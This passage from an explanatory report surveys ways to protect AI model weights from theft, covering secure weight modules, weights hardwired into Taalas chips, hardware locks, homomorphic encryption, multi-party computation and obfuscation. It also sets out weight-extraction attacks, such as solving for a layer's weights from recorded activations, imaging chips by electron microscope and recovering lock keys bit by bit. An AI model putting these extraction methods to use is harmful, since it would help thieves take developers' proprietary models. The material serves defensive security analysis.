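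### What a developer would give up

Fine-tuning (training a finished model further) changes the weights, so a model in a write-once store can't be fine-tuned. This is partly an advantage, because researchers have removed models' safeguards with fairly few fine-tuning examples, and an attacker who took over a module couldn't do this to the model inside.

A module could still allow limited customization through an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside the fixed ones. In the common LoRA method, a layer calculates

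*y* = *W x* + *B* (*A x*)

where *W* is the original table of weights and *A* and *B* are much smaller tables. If *W* has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million weights. With a typical choice of 16 rows for *A* and 16 columns for *B*, the adapter adds only 256,000, or 0.4 percent. The module would have to accept only adapters that the developer had signed, because an attacker could design one to make the answers reveal more about *W*.

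Debugging and interpretability research conflict with secrecy more directly. Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour, and researchers usually begin by recording the intermediate values. Suppose they record the inputs and outputs of one layer for many tokens, and put the inputs side by side in a table *X* and the outputs in a table *Y*. Then

*Y* = *W X*, so *W* = *Y X*⁻¹

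Recovering the weights of a layer with 10,000 inputs takes 10,000 independent examples of its inputs and outputs. Every token in a prompt supplies one, so a single long prompt could in principle be enough. Rounding errors would increase the number needed, but a port that output all the intermediate values would still reveal the model's weights.

*AI Security Priorities* suggests signed error reports and restricted measurements instead. For example, a module might calculate one score for a suspicious internal pattern and output only that score. Engineers would then have to decide in advance which patterns to look for, which is hard for a fault nobody has seen before.

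The developer could do fine-tuning and research on ordinary accelerators before loading the model into the modules. But the weights would then also exist on machines with weaker protection, and a thief would probably target those instead. The module therefore makes most sense for the many servers that answer users' requests, especially those in other companies' data centers.

The chips would also be hard to update. Nobody can repair a flaw in a finished chip's circuits. Firmware is easier to change, but the key broker has to approve each new version and reject the old one. An attacker who stole the update-signing key might try to install firmware that released the weights, so the researchers want hardware to enforce the most important restrictions in a way that no software can override. A new type of model might also need an operation that the chip lacks, and the developer would then have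 to wait for new chips.

The proposal is also hard to apply to large models because it stores the weights in the chip's own memory. If each chip could hold 100 MB of weights, the one-terabyte example model would need 10,000 chips. A practical module would probably have to keep the weights in separate memory chips inside the enclosure, preferably encrypted.

Even if each chip had as much memory as today's accelerators, the example model would need at least six chips, and the links between them would carry intermediate values. An attacker who recorded this traffic could use the equation above. If the attacker could also send forged messages to a chip in the middle of the model, they could choose its inputs, which would make the calculation even easier. The modules would therefore have to encrypt their links and accept messages only from each other, or share one large enclosure, which would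 be harder to cool and repair.

### Models built into the circuit

Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, has gone further than a write-once store by making the weights part of the chip. Its HC1, introduced in February 2026, contains Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion weights. According to Bajic's *The path to ubiquitous AI*, the company's account of the chip, Taalas measured a speed of 17,000 tokens per second for each user, nearly ten times as fast as the best alternative. To fit the model on the chip, Taalas stored each weight in only 3 or 6 bits, which made the answers somewhat worse.

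The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) reports that the weights are in mask ROM, a read-only memory whose contents are fixed during manufacturing. Bajic, the company's co-founder, told the publication that a single transistor can store a four-bit weight and multiply by it, but would not explain how. A smaller area of ordinary memory holds the working data of conversations and any LoRA adapters. Taalas makes a chip for a different model by changing two of the metal layers, and says it can go from a set of weights to working cards in two months.

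This helps only with chips the factory has not made yet. A customer who wants a new model has to replace the chips already installed, according to Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference*.

An HC1 holds 8 billion weights, so a model with a trillion would need 125 of them. Taalas expected its next generation to hold 20 billion per chip, which would reduce that to 50. Taalas planned to put a leading model on a group of these chips by the winter. It has published a speed of about 12,000 tokens per second for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights, but Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* describes this figure as simulated.

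AMD agreed in August to buy Taalas and plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs (AMD, 2026). According to a Russian news report, *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026), AMD completed the purchase in November. The price could reach $2.9 billion, including $1.4 billion in conditional payments. AMD has not announced which products will use the technology or when they will go on sale.

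### Permanent weights are not secret weights

Taalas builds model weights into the circuits of its chips, which it promotes for their speed and low cost. Weights stored this way are hard to change, but they may still be readable, and in some ways they are more exposed to theft than weights on a GPU.

| | GPU in confidential mode | Secure weight module (proposed) | Hardwired chip |
|---|---|---|---|
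| Can anyone change the weights? | Yes, by loading others | No, once loaded | No, though adapters can modify the model |
| Do the weights on the chip survive without power? | No | Depends on the type of memory | Yes |
| Can a tamper alarm erase them? | Yes, if it acts in time | Yes, if the memory allows it | No |
| Does the factory need the weights? | No | No | Yes |

The factory's role is a serious drawback for a developer with a secret model. The weights determine the pattern of the chip's metal layers, so anyone with the design files for those layers has a copy of the weights in another form. The developer would have to trust the chip designer and the factory, and make sure nobody kept a discarded mask or a faulty chip. Taalas's first product avoided this problem because it runs Llama, whose weights Meta had already published.

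A hardwired model might be harder for a remote intruder to steal, since the server would not need a file of the weights. But an intruder who could send a 1 to a multiplier and read the result would learn its weight. As in a secure weight module, the control circuits around the multipliers determine whether this is possible. Taalas has not published enough about its design for outsiders to tell.

A thief who stole the cards might not need to extract the weights. The weights remain on the chip when the power is off, so the cards could run the model in another server unless the designers had added some kind of lock. The thief could run only as many copies of the model as there were complete sets of stolen cards, but one set would be enough for a laboratory to try to extract the weights.

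In old chips, the contents of a ROM are sometimes visible, so engineers can read them from a photograph. *Two dies in one package* (2021) shows a close-up of a vintage ROM in which each 1 appears as a small oval bubble. The HC1 is much harder to examine because its smallest features are far too small for an ordinary microscope. An attacker would have to strip the chip layer by layer and use an electron microscope. There seems to be no public example of anyone reading a model's weights from such a modern chip.

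Some researchers assume that physical attackers can read weights from other kinds of chip. *SNNGX* (2024) assumes that attackers can read weights stored in RRAM, a type of memory that keeps its contents without power, even when the chip is off. *Efficient and Encrypted Inference using Binarized Neural Networks within In-Memory Computing Architectures* (2025) makes a similar assumption. Neither paper tests it, and RRAM stores data differently from mask ROM.

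A rough calculation suggests that size alone would not protect a hardwired model. The HC1 has an area of 815 square millimetres, so an electron microscope that recorded one point every 5 nanometres would need about 3.3 × 10¹³ points for each layer. At ten million points a second, each layer would take 38 days. The differences between Taalas models should all lie in the two metal layers that the company changes, so a thief could image only those and finish in about 11 weeks.

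One microscope would need about ten years to read a trillion weights spread across 50 chips of the same size, but 50 microscopes would need only 11 weeks. These figures exclude the time needed to prepare the chips and correct mistakes. Even so, the work looks feasible with the staff and budget of the strongest class of attacker that RAND describes.

The thief might also learn how Taalas translates weights into metal by comparing an HC1 with the public weights of Llama 3.1 8B, the model it runs. A single wrong bit makes a decryption key useless, but a few errors in the copied weights would probably do little harm, because models usually still work after developers round off their weights.

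A designer could store the weights in scrambled form, so that recovering them would take a key as well as images of the chip. *Efficient and Encrypted Inference using Binarized Neural Networks within In-Memory Computing Architectures* proposes this for RRAM, with a key from a PUF in the device. A Taalas chip would need extra circuits to unscramble the weights, which could take away some of the speed and simplicity that the company gained by building them in.

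## Can a model be made useless on any other hardware?

Some researchers assume that a thief will get the weight file, and try to make it useless on any hardware except the developer's. In a data center, encryption already largely achieves this, because the key broker releases the key only to machines that pass attestation. But an edge device, such as a phone, a car or a factory camera, may have no connection to a key broker when it needs to run the model, and its owner can take it apart. Most of these hardware locks are designed for edge devices.

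Edge devices can expose model weights more than servers do. On many of them, the main processor and the AI accelerator share memory chips, so software on the main processor may be able to read the accelerator's data. In *TESSERA*, Naskar (2026) recovered every byte of the weights of three small models from a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small NVIDIA computer. The attack required administrator rights but no software flaw. According to *Preventing DNN Model IP Theft via Hardware Obfuscation*, attackers can also steal weights from a phone's AI processor by monitoring the connection to its memory.

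### A secret trained into the network

Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, trained networks to work only with a secret key held in the chip. They called the design a Hardware Protected Neural Network (HPNN). An ordinary neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. In many networks it passes on the sum if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. HPNN gives some neurons a key bit *K*, either 0 or 1, that can reverse the sign of the sum:

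*z* = (−1)ᴷ (*w* · *x* + *b*)

Here *x* is the list of inputs, *w* the neuron's weights and *b* a constant. If the sum is 3, a neuron with *K* = 0 outputs 3. With *K* = 1, the sum becomes −3 and the neuron outputs 0. The developer chooses the key before training, so the weights adapt to it. After training, the developer can publish the file. Without the right key, accuracy dropped by 73 to 80 percent, depending on the network and the test.

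Unlike encryption, HPNN keeps the weights locked even while the model runs. Someone who copied the device's memory, as Naskar did, would get the weights but not the key. But a model trained for one key works only with that key, so every authorized device needs the same key.

Fine-tuning does not seem to be an efficient way around HPNN. Chakraborty and colleagues reported that their design withstood it, and a thief who starts with a random wrong key needs more computing power to repair the model than to train a new one. But Li, Zhao and colleagues recovered the key itself in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks* (2024). Their attacker has the published file and a working device, and can query the device but cannot read its key.

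The attacker looks for an input that makes one neuron's sum exactly zero, then changes the input slightly so that only this neuron's sum rises and the others in its layer stay the same. If *K* = 0, the neuron switches on and the device's answer changes. If *K* = 1, the key turns the rise into a fall, so the neuron stays off and the answer stays the same. The attacker repeats this layer by layer. Where no suitable input exists, the attacker treats the missing key bits as adjustable numbers and trains them until a copy of the model gives the same answers as the device.

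An attacker who can test each bit of a 256-bit key separately has to solve only 256 small problems, rather than search 2²⁵⁶ possible keys. Li and colleagues concluded that HPNN-style locking and all the variants they could foresee are insecure. Their attack relies on neurons that switch on sharply at zero, so it would have to be adapted for the many language models that use smoother functions. Pasquini (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Hiding Keys in Neural Networks*, had already extracted key bits from a different key-based network with fairly little effort.

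*Edge Deep Learning Model Protection via Neuron Authorization* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes a related design called EdgePro, which fixes a few neurons in each layer at secret values that act as passwords. The researchers train the network on half the data with the passwords in place and correct answers, and on the other half with no passwords and wrong answers. The lock reduced accuracy by only about 1 percent and withstood the researchers' own attempts to remove it, including by fine-tuning. However, the device has to insert the passwords whenever it runs the model, and the researchers assume an attacker who can read the device's memory at any time and who might therefore well find the passwords there.

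### Keys from the chip's own irregularities

HPNN needs a safe place to store its key. *RBNN* (2021) argues that cheaper phones are unlikely to have one, and proposes deriving the key from a PUF instead, using SRAM, a fast type of memory found in most chips. When the power comes on, each SRAM cell settles at 0 or 1, and tiny manufacturing differences make many cells each return to their own value every time.

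Singh, Zahoor and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Architecture for Neural Networks and Security Primitives using RRAM Crossbar*, describe how a PUF can lock a model. With the error correction that many other designs need, the procedure is:

1. **Enrolment.** Before the device leaves a trusted place, the developer sends it a challenge, such as a list of memory addresses, and records the response. Repeated readings show which bits are stable.
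2. **Error correction.** The developer derives a key from the response and stores helper data for correcting later readings, as in the self-measuring enclosures described earlier.
3. **Encryption.** The developer encrypts the weights with the key and sends them to the device with the challenge and the helper data.
4. **Decryption.** The device answers the challenge again, corrects the errors, recovers the key and decrypts the weights. Any other device would give a different response and get the wrong key.

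Manufacturers usually have to design a PUF into the chip. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (Li and Merchant, 2026) reviews 37 "software PUFs", which need only new software on existing hardware. In the designs that use SRAM start-up values, two devices' responses differed on average in 43 to 51 percent of their bits, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Repeated readings from one device differed in less than 10 percent of their bits.

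The helper data isn't secret, and it reveals something about the response. Suppose the developer uses a 1,000-bit response to protect a 256-bit key. The helper data can then reveal up to 744 bits about the response. If the response is completely random, an attacker still has to guess 256 bits. If it contains only 800 bits of randomness, as few as 56 may be left, and a well-funded attacker could try all 2⁵⁶ possibilities. Li and Merchant cite only four studies that measured how much randomness survives error correction or how much the helper data reveals.

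Speed is another difficulty. SRAM start-up values are normally available only when the device boots. Some designs wait for ordinary memory to start losing its data, which takes about one to six minutes. Reading that memory too fast and recording the errors takes only 3 to 90 milliseconds, but the software must be able to change the memory's timing, which manufacturers often don't allow. Designs that overclock a processor until it makes mistakes could respond in microseconds, but nobody has demonstrated one on an unmodified commercial processor.

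Most importantly, software can query the PUF. Li and Merchant warn that an attacker who controls the operating system may be able to do so repeatedly and record the responses. If so, an attacker with the kind of access Naskar had could obtain the key from the device itself.

### Good keys, weak scrambling

A PUF also can't make up for a poor method of scrambling the weights. *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (Basak, Patil and colleagues, 2025) broke a scheme for RRAM chips. Each layer had a table of weights with 512 columns, and each bit of a 256-bit key determined whether two neighbouring columns were swapped. The designers had reported that this reduced the accuracy of a network that recognizes handwritten digits from 96 to 53 percent. With a separate key for each of three layers, a thief would face 2⁷⁶⁸ combinations.

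The researchers assumed that the thief had read the scrambled weights from the chip and had 5,000 labelled images. They tried each key bit both ways and kept whichever setting made the network more accurate. In about seven minutes they recovered 85 percent of the bits and raised accuracy to 93 percent. Training a new network on the same images gave only 59 percent accuracy. They used one key for all three layers to simplify the experiment, so separate keys might have slowed the attack.

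The scheme gets its keys from a good source, but the attack works because a partly correct key gives a partly working model. Standard encryption such as AES doesn't have this weakness, since decrypting with a key that has one wrong bit produces gibberish.

### Soft locks

Chips differ in the arithmetic they do well. Some support four-bit numbers, for example, and some save time by skipping weights that are zero. Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, use these differences to make soft locks, which let a stolen model run on other chips but make it slow or inaccurate. To lock a model to a certain sparsity (the share of its weights that are zero), they fine-tune it to minimize

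*J* = *ℓ*(*f*(*x*, *p*₁), *y*) + *λ* (*ε* − *ℓ*(*f*(*x*, *p*₂), *y*))²

- *f*(*x*, *p*) is the model's answer to input *x* after the software has set a fraction *p* of the weights to zero.
- *y* is the correct answer, and *ℓ* measures the error, meaning how far the model's answer is from *y*.
- *p*₁ is the authorized sparsity and *p*₂ the unauthorized one. The first term therefore rewards good answers on authorized hardware.
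- *ε* is the error the developer wants on other hardware. The squared term is smallest when the error at *p*₂ equals *ε*, so training makes the model that bad.
- *λ* sets how much the second goal counts relative to the first.

The researchers used *λ* = 1 and *ε* = 5. Under cross-entropy, the most common measure of error, an error of 5 means the model gives the correct answer a probability of *e*⁻⁵, about 0.7 percent. One locked image classifier was right 93 percent of the time at the authorized sparsity. With a quarter of its weights set to zero, it was right 10 percent of the time, no better than guessing among ten categories.

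The same formula can lock a model to a number format instead of a sparsity. A classifier locked to a 16-bit format scored 90 percent in that format and 18 percent when the researchers converted it to 8-bit integers. But when they tried to allow one 8-bit format and block another, accuracy in the allowed format fell to 47 percent because the two formats were too similar for the model to work in only one.

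Clifford and colleagues also tried to break their locks. Retraining for about five passes through the training data restored most of the accuracy of a model locked at 50 percent sparsity, but models locked at 5 and 25 percent did not recover fully. In some cases, just adding random noise to the weights repaired much of the damage, with far less computation than retraining.

A thief can also leave the lock in place and imitate the authorized hardware in software. In a test with a language model of 2.7 billion weights, this cut speed by a little under half, so about twice as many chips would make up for it. The extra chips would cost little compared with training a leading model. A soft lock also doesn't stop a thief who uses the same kind of accelerator as the developer, as someone who steals a leading model may well do.

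### A million guesses

Clifford and colleagues' hard locks encrypt or shuffle the weights, using a fingerprint of the chip as the key. Their test model, a small image classifier, scored 95.4 percent with the right fingerprint and 10 percent with a wrong one.

For the clock fingerprint, a program counts how many clock cycles a GPU takes to add numbers repeatedly. The count has five hexadecimal digits, and each digit has 16 possible values, or 4 bits. The fingerprint can therefore contain at most 5 × 4 = 20 bits, which allows

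2²⁰ = 1,048,576

possible keys. An ordinary 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷. Each guess on the test model took between 0.3 and 2.7 seconds of processor time, depending on how the researchers had scrambled the weights. A thief could try every key in 4 to 33 days on one processor, or in less than eight hours on 100.

The researchers try to make each guess require more computation. Real weights usually cluster around zero, while weights decrypted with the wrong key are spread evenly, so a thief can reject a wrong key without running the model. If the developer converts the weights to an even spread before encrypting them, right and wrong keys both produce plausible weights, and the thief has to run the model to tell them apart. If decrypting, loading and testing the one-terabyte example model took an eight-accelerator server 100 seconds per guess, trying every key would take one server 3.3 years,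 or 100 servers 12 days.

A thief might not need to guess the key, because GPUs built on the same chip design can have the same clock fingerprint, as the RTX 3090 and RTX A6000 did. Anyone with the right model of GPU can measure the key, and Clifford and colleagues published the fingerprints of several popular GPUs.

Their rounding fingerprint comes from the tiny errors GPUs make when they round results. These errors also match between GPUs of the same model running the same software version. A software update can change them and lock out the legitimate owner. Only the PUF fingerprint can identify an individual GPU, and it is the only one of the three that the researchers rate as infeasible to guess.

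Clifford and colleagues state that none of their locks is secure on its own, and that a knowledgeable attacker with enough effort and access could bypass them. They meant the locks to complement encryption and secure hardware, and did not design them to withstand an attacker with physical access to an authorized device.

### Decrypting on the way to the accelerator

Naskar's proposed defence, Tessera, keeps the weights encrypted in the shared memory. A circuit between the memory and the accelerator decrypts them in blocks of 64 bytes, so readable weights exist only inside the accelerator. For a block at address *A*, the calculation is

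*M* = *C* ⊕ *E*(*K*, *A*)

where *C* is the encrypted block, *M* the readable weights and *E*(*K*, *A*) a string of bits computed from the key and the address. The symbol ⊕ again means flipping a bit wherever the other string has a 1. The circuit can compute *E*(*K*, *A*) before the encrypted block arrives, so decryption adds almost no delay. On the Jetson, this calculation took 16.8 nanoseconds and fetching data from memory took 43.2.

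Naskar projects that Tessera could deliver 22.1 GB per second, or 98.4 percent of the memory's maximum speed. Nobody has built the chip, so the figure comes from a model based on measured delays. An H100's memory is about 136 times as fast, so an accelerator like that would need many of these circuits. At Naskar's estimate of 0.04 square millimetres each, 136 of them would take up about 5 square millimetres, less than 1 percent of a large AI chip. If the design scales that simply, it could also help data-center accelerators, because Hopper and Blackwell leave weights readable in HBM.

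The developer encrypts the model's key separately for each device, using a public key whose matching private key never leaves the chip. The developer can then send the same encrypted weights to every device, but a model key extracted from one device would decrypt every copy.

Tessera does not protect against attackers who open the chip, disturb its power supply or measure its emissions. It also can't detect changes to the encrypted weights. Flipping a bit of *C* flips the same bit of *M*, so an attacker who can write to the memory could sabotage the model without knowing the key. Naskar calls this the most urgent gap to close before anyone uses the design in a product.

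### Tests on small models

Researchers have tested these locks on models far smaller than those that leading companies want to protect.

| Lock | What the researchers tested | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| PUF key in an RRAM chip (Singh and colleagues) | One multiplication on a 16 × 16 grid | 256 |
| Column swapping (attacked by Basak and colleagues) | Recognizing handwritten digits | About 0.8 million |
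| Hard locks (Clifford and colleagues) | Image classifier | Over 10 million |
| Soft locks, effect on accuracy (Clifford and colleagues) | BERT, a language model from 2018 | About 110 million |
| Soft locks, cost of imitating the hardware (Clifford and colleagues) | OPT-2.7B, a language model | 2.7 billion |

The example model has about 9,000 times as many weights as BERT. Size matters less for locks that encrypt a finished file, because the work grows in proportion to the number of weights and the device does it once, when it loads the model. Soft locks require fine-tuning, which is expensive for a large model. HPNN and EdgePro are the hardest to scale up, because the developer has to build the lock into training. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run is unlikely to risk it on a method tested only on small networks, especially since it couldn't change the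 key afterwards without further training.

### One authorized device is enough

Even a lock that scaled perfectly would have to open on authorized devices, and an attacker who has one may be able to recover the unlocked weights. With Clifford and colleagues' hard locks, the device unlocks the weights as it loads them, so an attacker who can read its memory can copy them. With a software PUF, the attacker may be able to get the key by requesting it. HPNN never unlocks the weights in memory, but an attacker can work out the key from a working device's outputs. With Tessera, the attacker would have to extract the weights or the key from the chip itself, for example through a side channel, which is harder.

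This is a serious problem for products with many owners. If a carmaker sells a million cars with the same model inside, only one buyer has to recover the weights, which will then run on ordinary chips. In a data center, fewer people can reach an authorized machine, but an intruder who has taken over the server already has access to one. These locks are most useful against a thief who has only the file, and ordinary encryption also stops that thief as long as the key is safe.

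## Could cryptography protect weights without trusted hardware?

All the protections described so far depend on a chip that can use the weights without revealing them. Two cryptographic methods would remove the need to trust that chip, because they let a computer calculate with numbers it cannot read. Researchers have used both to run language models with 8 billion weights, mostly to keep users' prompts private, but the models ran several hundred to more than ten thousand times more slowly than normal. In other theoretical work, researchers accept some trusted hardware and study how small it can be.

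### Arithmetic on encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer combine encrypted numbers without decrypting them. If *E*(*a*) is the encrypted form of *a*, the computer can calculate

*E*(*a*), *E*(*b*) → *E*(*a* + *b*) or *E*(*a* × *b*)

A language model can run on additions and multiplications alone if polynomials replace the more complicated functions between the multiplications. A developer could therefore encrypt the weights and send them to a rented server, which would compute on them in encrypted form and return an answer that only the developer could decrypt. Someone who copied everything on the server, including the contents of its HBM, would get nothing usable.

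Computing on encrypted numbers is slow partly because a number can go through only a limited number of multiplications before the server has to refresh it with a long calculation called bootstrapping. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) describes a system that could do 13 multiplications in a row before each refresh, and each refresh took 0.37 seconds on an H100. The system needed 1,072 refreshes to write one token with GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million weights. The refreshes took about 395 of the 544 seconds spent on that token.

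*Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) distinguishes between using homomorphic encryption on a language model's weights and using it on users' queries. The fastest recent systems encrypt only the queries, so the server holds the weights in readable form and an intruder could copy them. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) state in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* that they do not protect the server's weights. Encrypting the weights as well would be slower, because multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by a readable one.

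The machine that decrypts the answers would also be a new weak point. A dishonest server could return some of the encrypted weights instead of an answer. If the developer's machine didn't detect this, it would decrypt the weights and send them to whoever had asked the question, who might be working with the thief. Homomorphic encryption does not by itself prove that the server did the right calculation. Kanpak and Unat also mention a known attack that can recover the key from decrypted results. It doesn't affect their system, because the user keeps those results private, but a developer who sent decrypted answers to strangers would have to guard against it.

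So the developer still needs one trustworthy computer, but it could be an ordinary machine in a guarded room because it would handle only the model's answers, not its arithmetic.

### Splitting the weights between servers

In multi-party computation (MPC), several computers calculate something together without any of them learning the others' data. A common method is additive secret sharing, which splits each number into random-looking shares that add up to it. Suppose two servers keep only the last two digits of every result, and the developer splits the weights 7 and 5 between them:

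| | Server A | Server B | Shares added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 62 | 45 | 107, so 7 |
| Second weight | 81 | 24 | 105, so 5 |
| Sum of the two weights | 43 | 69 | 112, so 12 |
| First weight times 3 | 86 | 35 | 121, so 21 |

Each server adds or multiplies its own shares without contacting the other. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes how this local computation makes linear operations efficient. Server A cannot learn anything about the first weight from its share of 62, however much computing power it has, because Server B's share could make the weight any possible value.

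Multiplying two secret numbers is harder. If the numbers are *a*₁ + *a*₂ and *b*₁ + *b*₂, the product includes *a*₁*b*₂ and *a*₂*b*₁, and neither server has both factors of either term. The servers have to exchange messages and use up random numbers prepared in advance. They can't avoid this by making the model's intermediate values public, because those values reveal the weights.

*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) used this approach to process 64 tokens with Llama 3.1 8B in 10.6 seconds. The servers also needed 160 GB of key material, prepared in advance and usable only once. The developer could prepare it, but would have to send the servers a new set for every 64 tokens. By default the system protects only the user's data and treats the weights as public. It can also work with secret-shared weights, but the timings do not cover that case.

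An intruder who breaks into both servers, or a company that runs both, can add the two shares together and recover the weights. Different parties should therefore run the servers, but the computation slows down when the servers are far apart. Ma and colleagues measured 3.0 seconds for one pass through BERT-large, a small language model, and projected 8.5 seconds over a local network and 23.4 seconds over a long-distance one.

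If the developer ran one of the two servers, nobody could use the model without the developer taking part. A thief who stole the other server's share could not run even one copy of the model.

### Running times

*Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports what seems to be the fastest published run of a model with 8 billion weights under homomorphic encryption. On one B200 GPU, the system took 241 seconds to process a 128-token prompt, about 12,000 times as long as the 0.02 seconds needed without encryption. On one H100 it took 370 seconds, almost the same as the 366 seconds that Fan and colleagues measured with separate software.

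| Method | Work | Hardware | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No encryption | Read 128 tokens, Llama 3 8B | One B200 | 0.02 s | Jayashankar and colleagues |
| Homomorphic | Same | One B200 | 241 s | Jayashankar and colleagues |
| Homomorphic | Same | Eight B200s | 43 s | Jayashankar and colleagues |
| Homomorphic | Same | One H100 | 366 s | Fan and colleagues |
| Homomorphic | Write one token, GPT-2 small | One H100 | 544 s | Kanpak and Unat |
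| MPC, two servers | Process 64 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B | Two RTX PRO 6000s | 10.6 s | Ma and colleagues |

The time needed to write text is harder to estimate than the time needed to read it. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports about 97 seconds per token for Llama 3 8B on one A100, an older NVIDIA GPU, but this figure is a sum of timings of separate parts. Kanpak and Unat's formula gives about 26 minutes per token for the refreshes alone, which is about 16 times as long. The two systems arrange the encrypted data differently, which may explain much of the gap, but the 97 seconds is probably optimistic. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that the first MPC system to run a model with 7 billion weights needed three servers and about 5 minutes per token.

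These times are falling quickly. An earlier system took 602 seconds on one A100 to run a single input through BERT-base, which has about 110 million weights. Jayashankar and colleagues cut that to 66 seconds on the same type of GPU and 8.8 seconds on eight B200s. Specialised chips might help further, though perhaps not by much. The fastest design in the team's comparison, which exists only in simulation, was 4.4 times as fast as the eight B200s.

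The one-terabyte example model has 125 times as many weights as Llama 3 8B. If the time grew in proportion, eight B200s would take an hour and a half to process a 128-token prompt, even with the weights unencrypted.

Memory would be a bigger problem. The 8 billion weights took up 112 TB in the form that homomorphic arithmetic requires. Jayashankar and colleagues compressed them to just under 1 TB by exploiting repeated patterns, but encryption would hide those patterns. Encryption also roughly doubles the size, so encrypted weights in the same layout would take up about 224 TB for Llama and 28,000 TB for the example model.

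### Programs that nobody can understand

Both methods require the developer, or a second server, to help with every answer. Program obfuscation would remove that requirement. It rewrites a program so that it gives the same answers but its code is unintelligible. In the ideal version, called a virtual black box, someone who has the code can learn nothing more from it than they could by running the program and seeing its answers. A developer could then publish an obfuscated model without revealing its weights.

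Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a paper from 2001, proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. The main idea is to feed one program to another. Choose two long random numbers, *a* and *b*, and write two programs:

- *C* outputs *b* if its input is *a*, and 0 for any other input.
- *D* takes a program as its input and runs that program on *a*. It outputs 1 if the result is *b*, and 0 otherwise.

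Someone who can only run *C* on inputs they choose will almost certainly never guess *a*, so to them *C* looks the same as a program that always outputs 0. Someone who has the code of both programs can tell them apart by giving each to *D*, which outputs 1 for *C* and 0 for the other program. Obfuscation can't prevent this, because the obfuscated *C* still has to output *b* when *D* runs it on *a*. The full proof combines *C* and *D* into one program.

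The programs in the proof are contrived, so the proof doesn't rule out obfuscating a language model, but it does mean that a developer can't rely on a general-purpose obfuscator with the ideal guarantee. Cryptographers have since worked on a weaker guarantee called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size always give the same answers, nobody can tell their obfuscated versions apart. This guarantees only that an obfuscated model reveals no more than other programs of that size with the same answers would, and those programs might reveal a lot. There seems to be no public example of a useful language model being run this way.

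### Why software can't prevent its own copying

Even perfect obfuscation would not stop someone from copying the obfuscated file. A program's behavior depends only on its code and its inputs, including anything it reads from the computer, such as the time or a serial number. A thief who controls the computer can give every copy the same inputs, so every copy will behave like the original. The thief could then run the model without learning its weights.

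A developer can make a program check for permission from a server before it runs, but if the program's file contains everything needed to produce answers, a thief can imitate the server's reply or remove the check. The check works only if the server supplies something the file lacks, such as a decryption key or part of the calculation.

Some functions are impossible to protect even with perfect hardware, because their outputs reveal them. If a sealed device only multiplies its inputs by 10,000 secret weights and outputs the total, a user can learn one weight per query, as in the composition attack described earlier, and build a copy after 10,000 queries without opening the device. A password checker is the opposite extreme, because a wrong guess reveals almost nothing about the right password. A language model is between the two, and how closely a thief can imitate one through distillation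 is a practical question.

### How small can the trusted part be?

*Software Protection and Simulation on Oblivious RAMs* (Oded Goldreich and Rafail Ostrovsky, 1996) studies a computer with a tamper-proof processor and ordinary memory. The processor holds a key, and the memory holds the encrypted program. An attacker can't read the program but can see which memory addresses the processor uses, and the order of those addresses may reveal how the program works.

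Oblivious RAM keeps moving data around and adds unnecessary reads, so that the pattern of memory accesses reveals only how long the program runs. In the original design, the extra work per step grows with the cube of the logarithm of the running time. For a sense of scale, a terabyte contains about 2³⁴ blocks of 64 bytes, and 34³ is about 39,000. Later designs reduced the growth to roughly the logarithm itself.

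A language model may not need oblivious RAM. If every token uses all the weights in the same order, the memory addresses reveal only the model's architecture. In models that choose different groups of weights for different tokens, the addresses could also reveal something about the user's text. Without oblivious RAM, encrypted memory adds little overhead, but the tamper-proof processor still has to do all the arithmetic. For a large model, that processor would be an accelerator, with only the memory outside the tamper-proof boundary.

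*Universally Composable Multi-party Computation Using Tamper-Proof Hardware* (Katz, 2007) uses much simpler devices, hardware tokens that do only small cryptographic tasks. One person puts a program into a token and gives it to another, who can run the program on chosen inputs but can't open the token. Katz showed that people who exchange such tokens can carry out any joint calculation securely, without a trusted third party to set it up and without trusting each other's tokens. But the proof assumes that nobody can open the tokens, which real tamper-resistant devices can't guarantee.

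### Programs that run only once

*One-Time Programs* (Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum, 2008) showed that very simple tokens can limit how many times someone runs a program. Each token, called a one-time memory, holds two keys. When the user asks for one key, the token outputs it and makes the other permanently unavailable.

The program itself is a garbled circuit, a technique invented by Andrew Yao in the 1980s. It works roughly as follows:

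1. The developer writes the calculation as a circuit of simple logic gates, each with two input wires and one output wire.
2. The developer gives every wire two random keys, one meaning 0 and the other meaning 1.
3. For each gate, the developer makes a table of four encrypted entries, one for each combination of inputs. Each entry contains the correct key for the output wire and takes the matching pair of input keys to decrypt.
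4. The developer hands over the tables, one key for each bit of the weights, and a one-time memory for each bit of the user's input. The keys look random, so they don't show whether a weight bit is 0 or 1.
5. The user gets one key from each one-time memory. With these, the user can decrypt exactly one entry per gate and work through the circuit to the answer.

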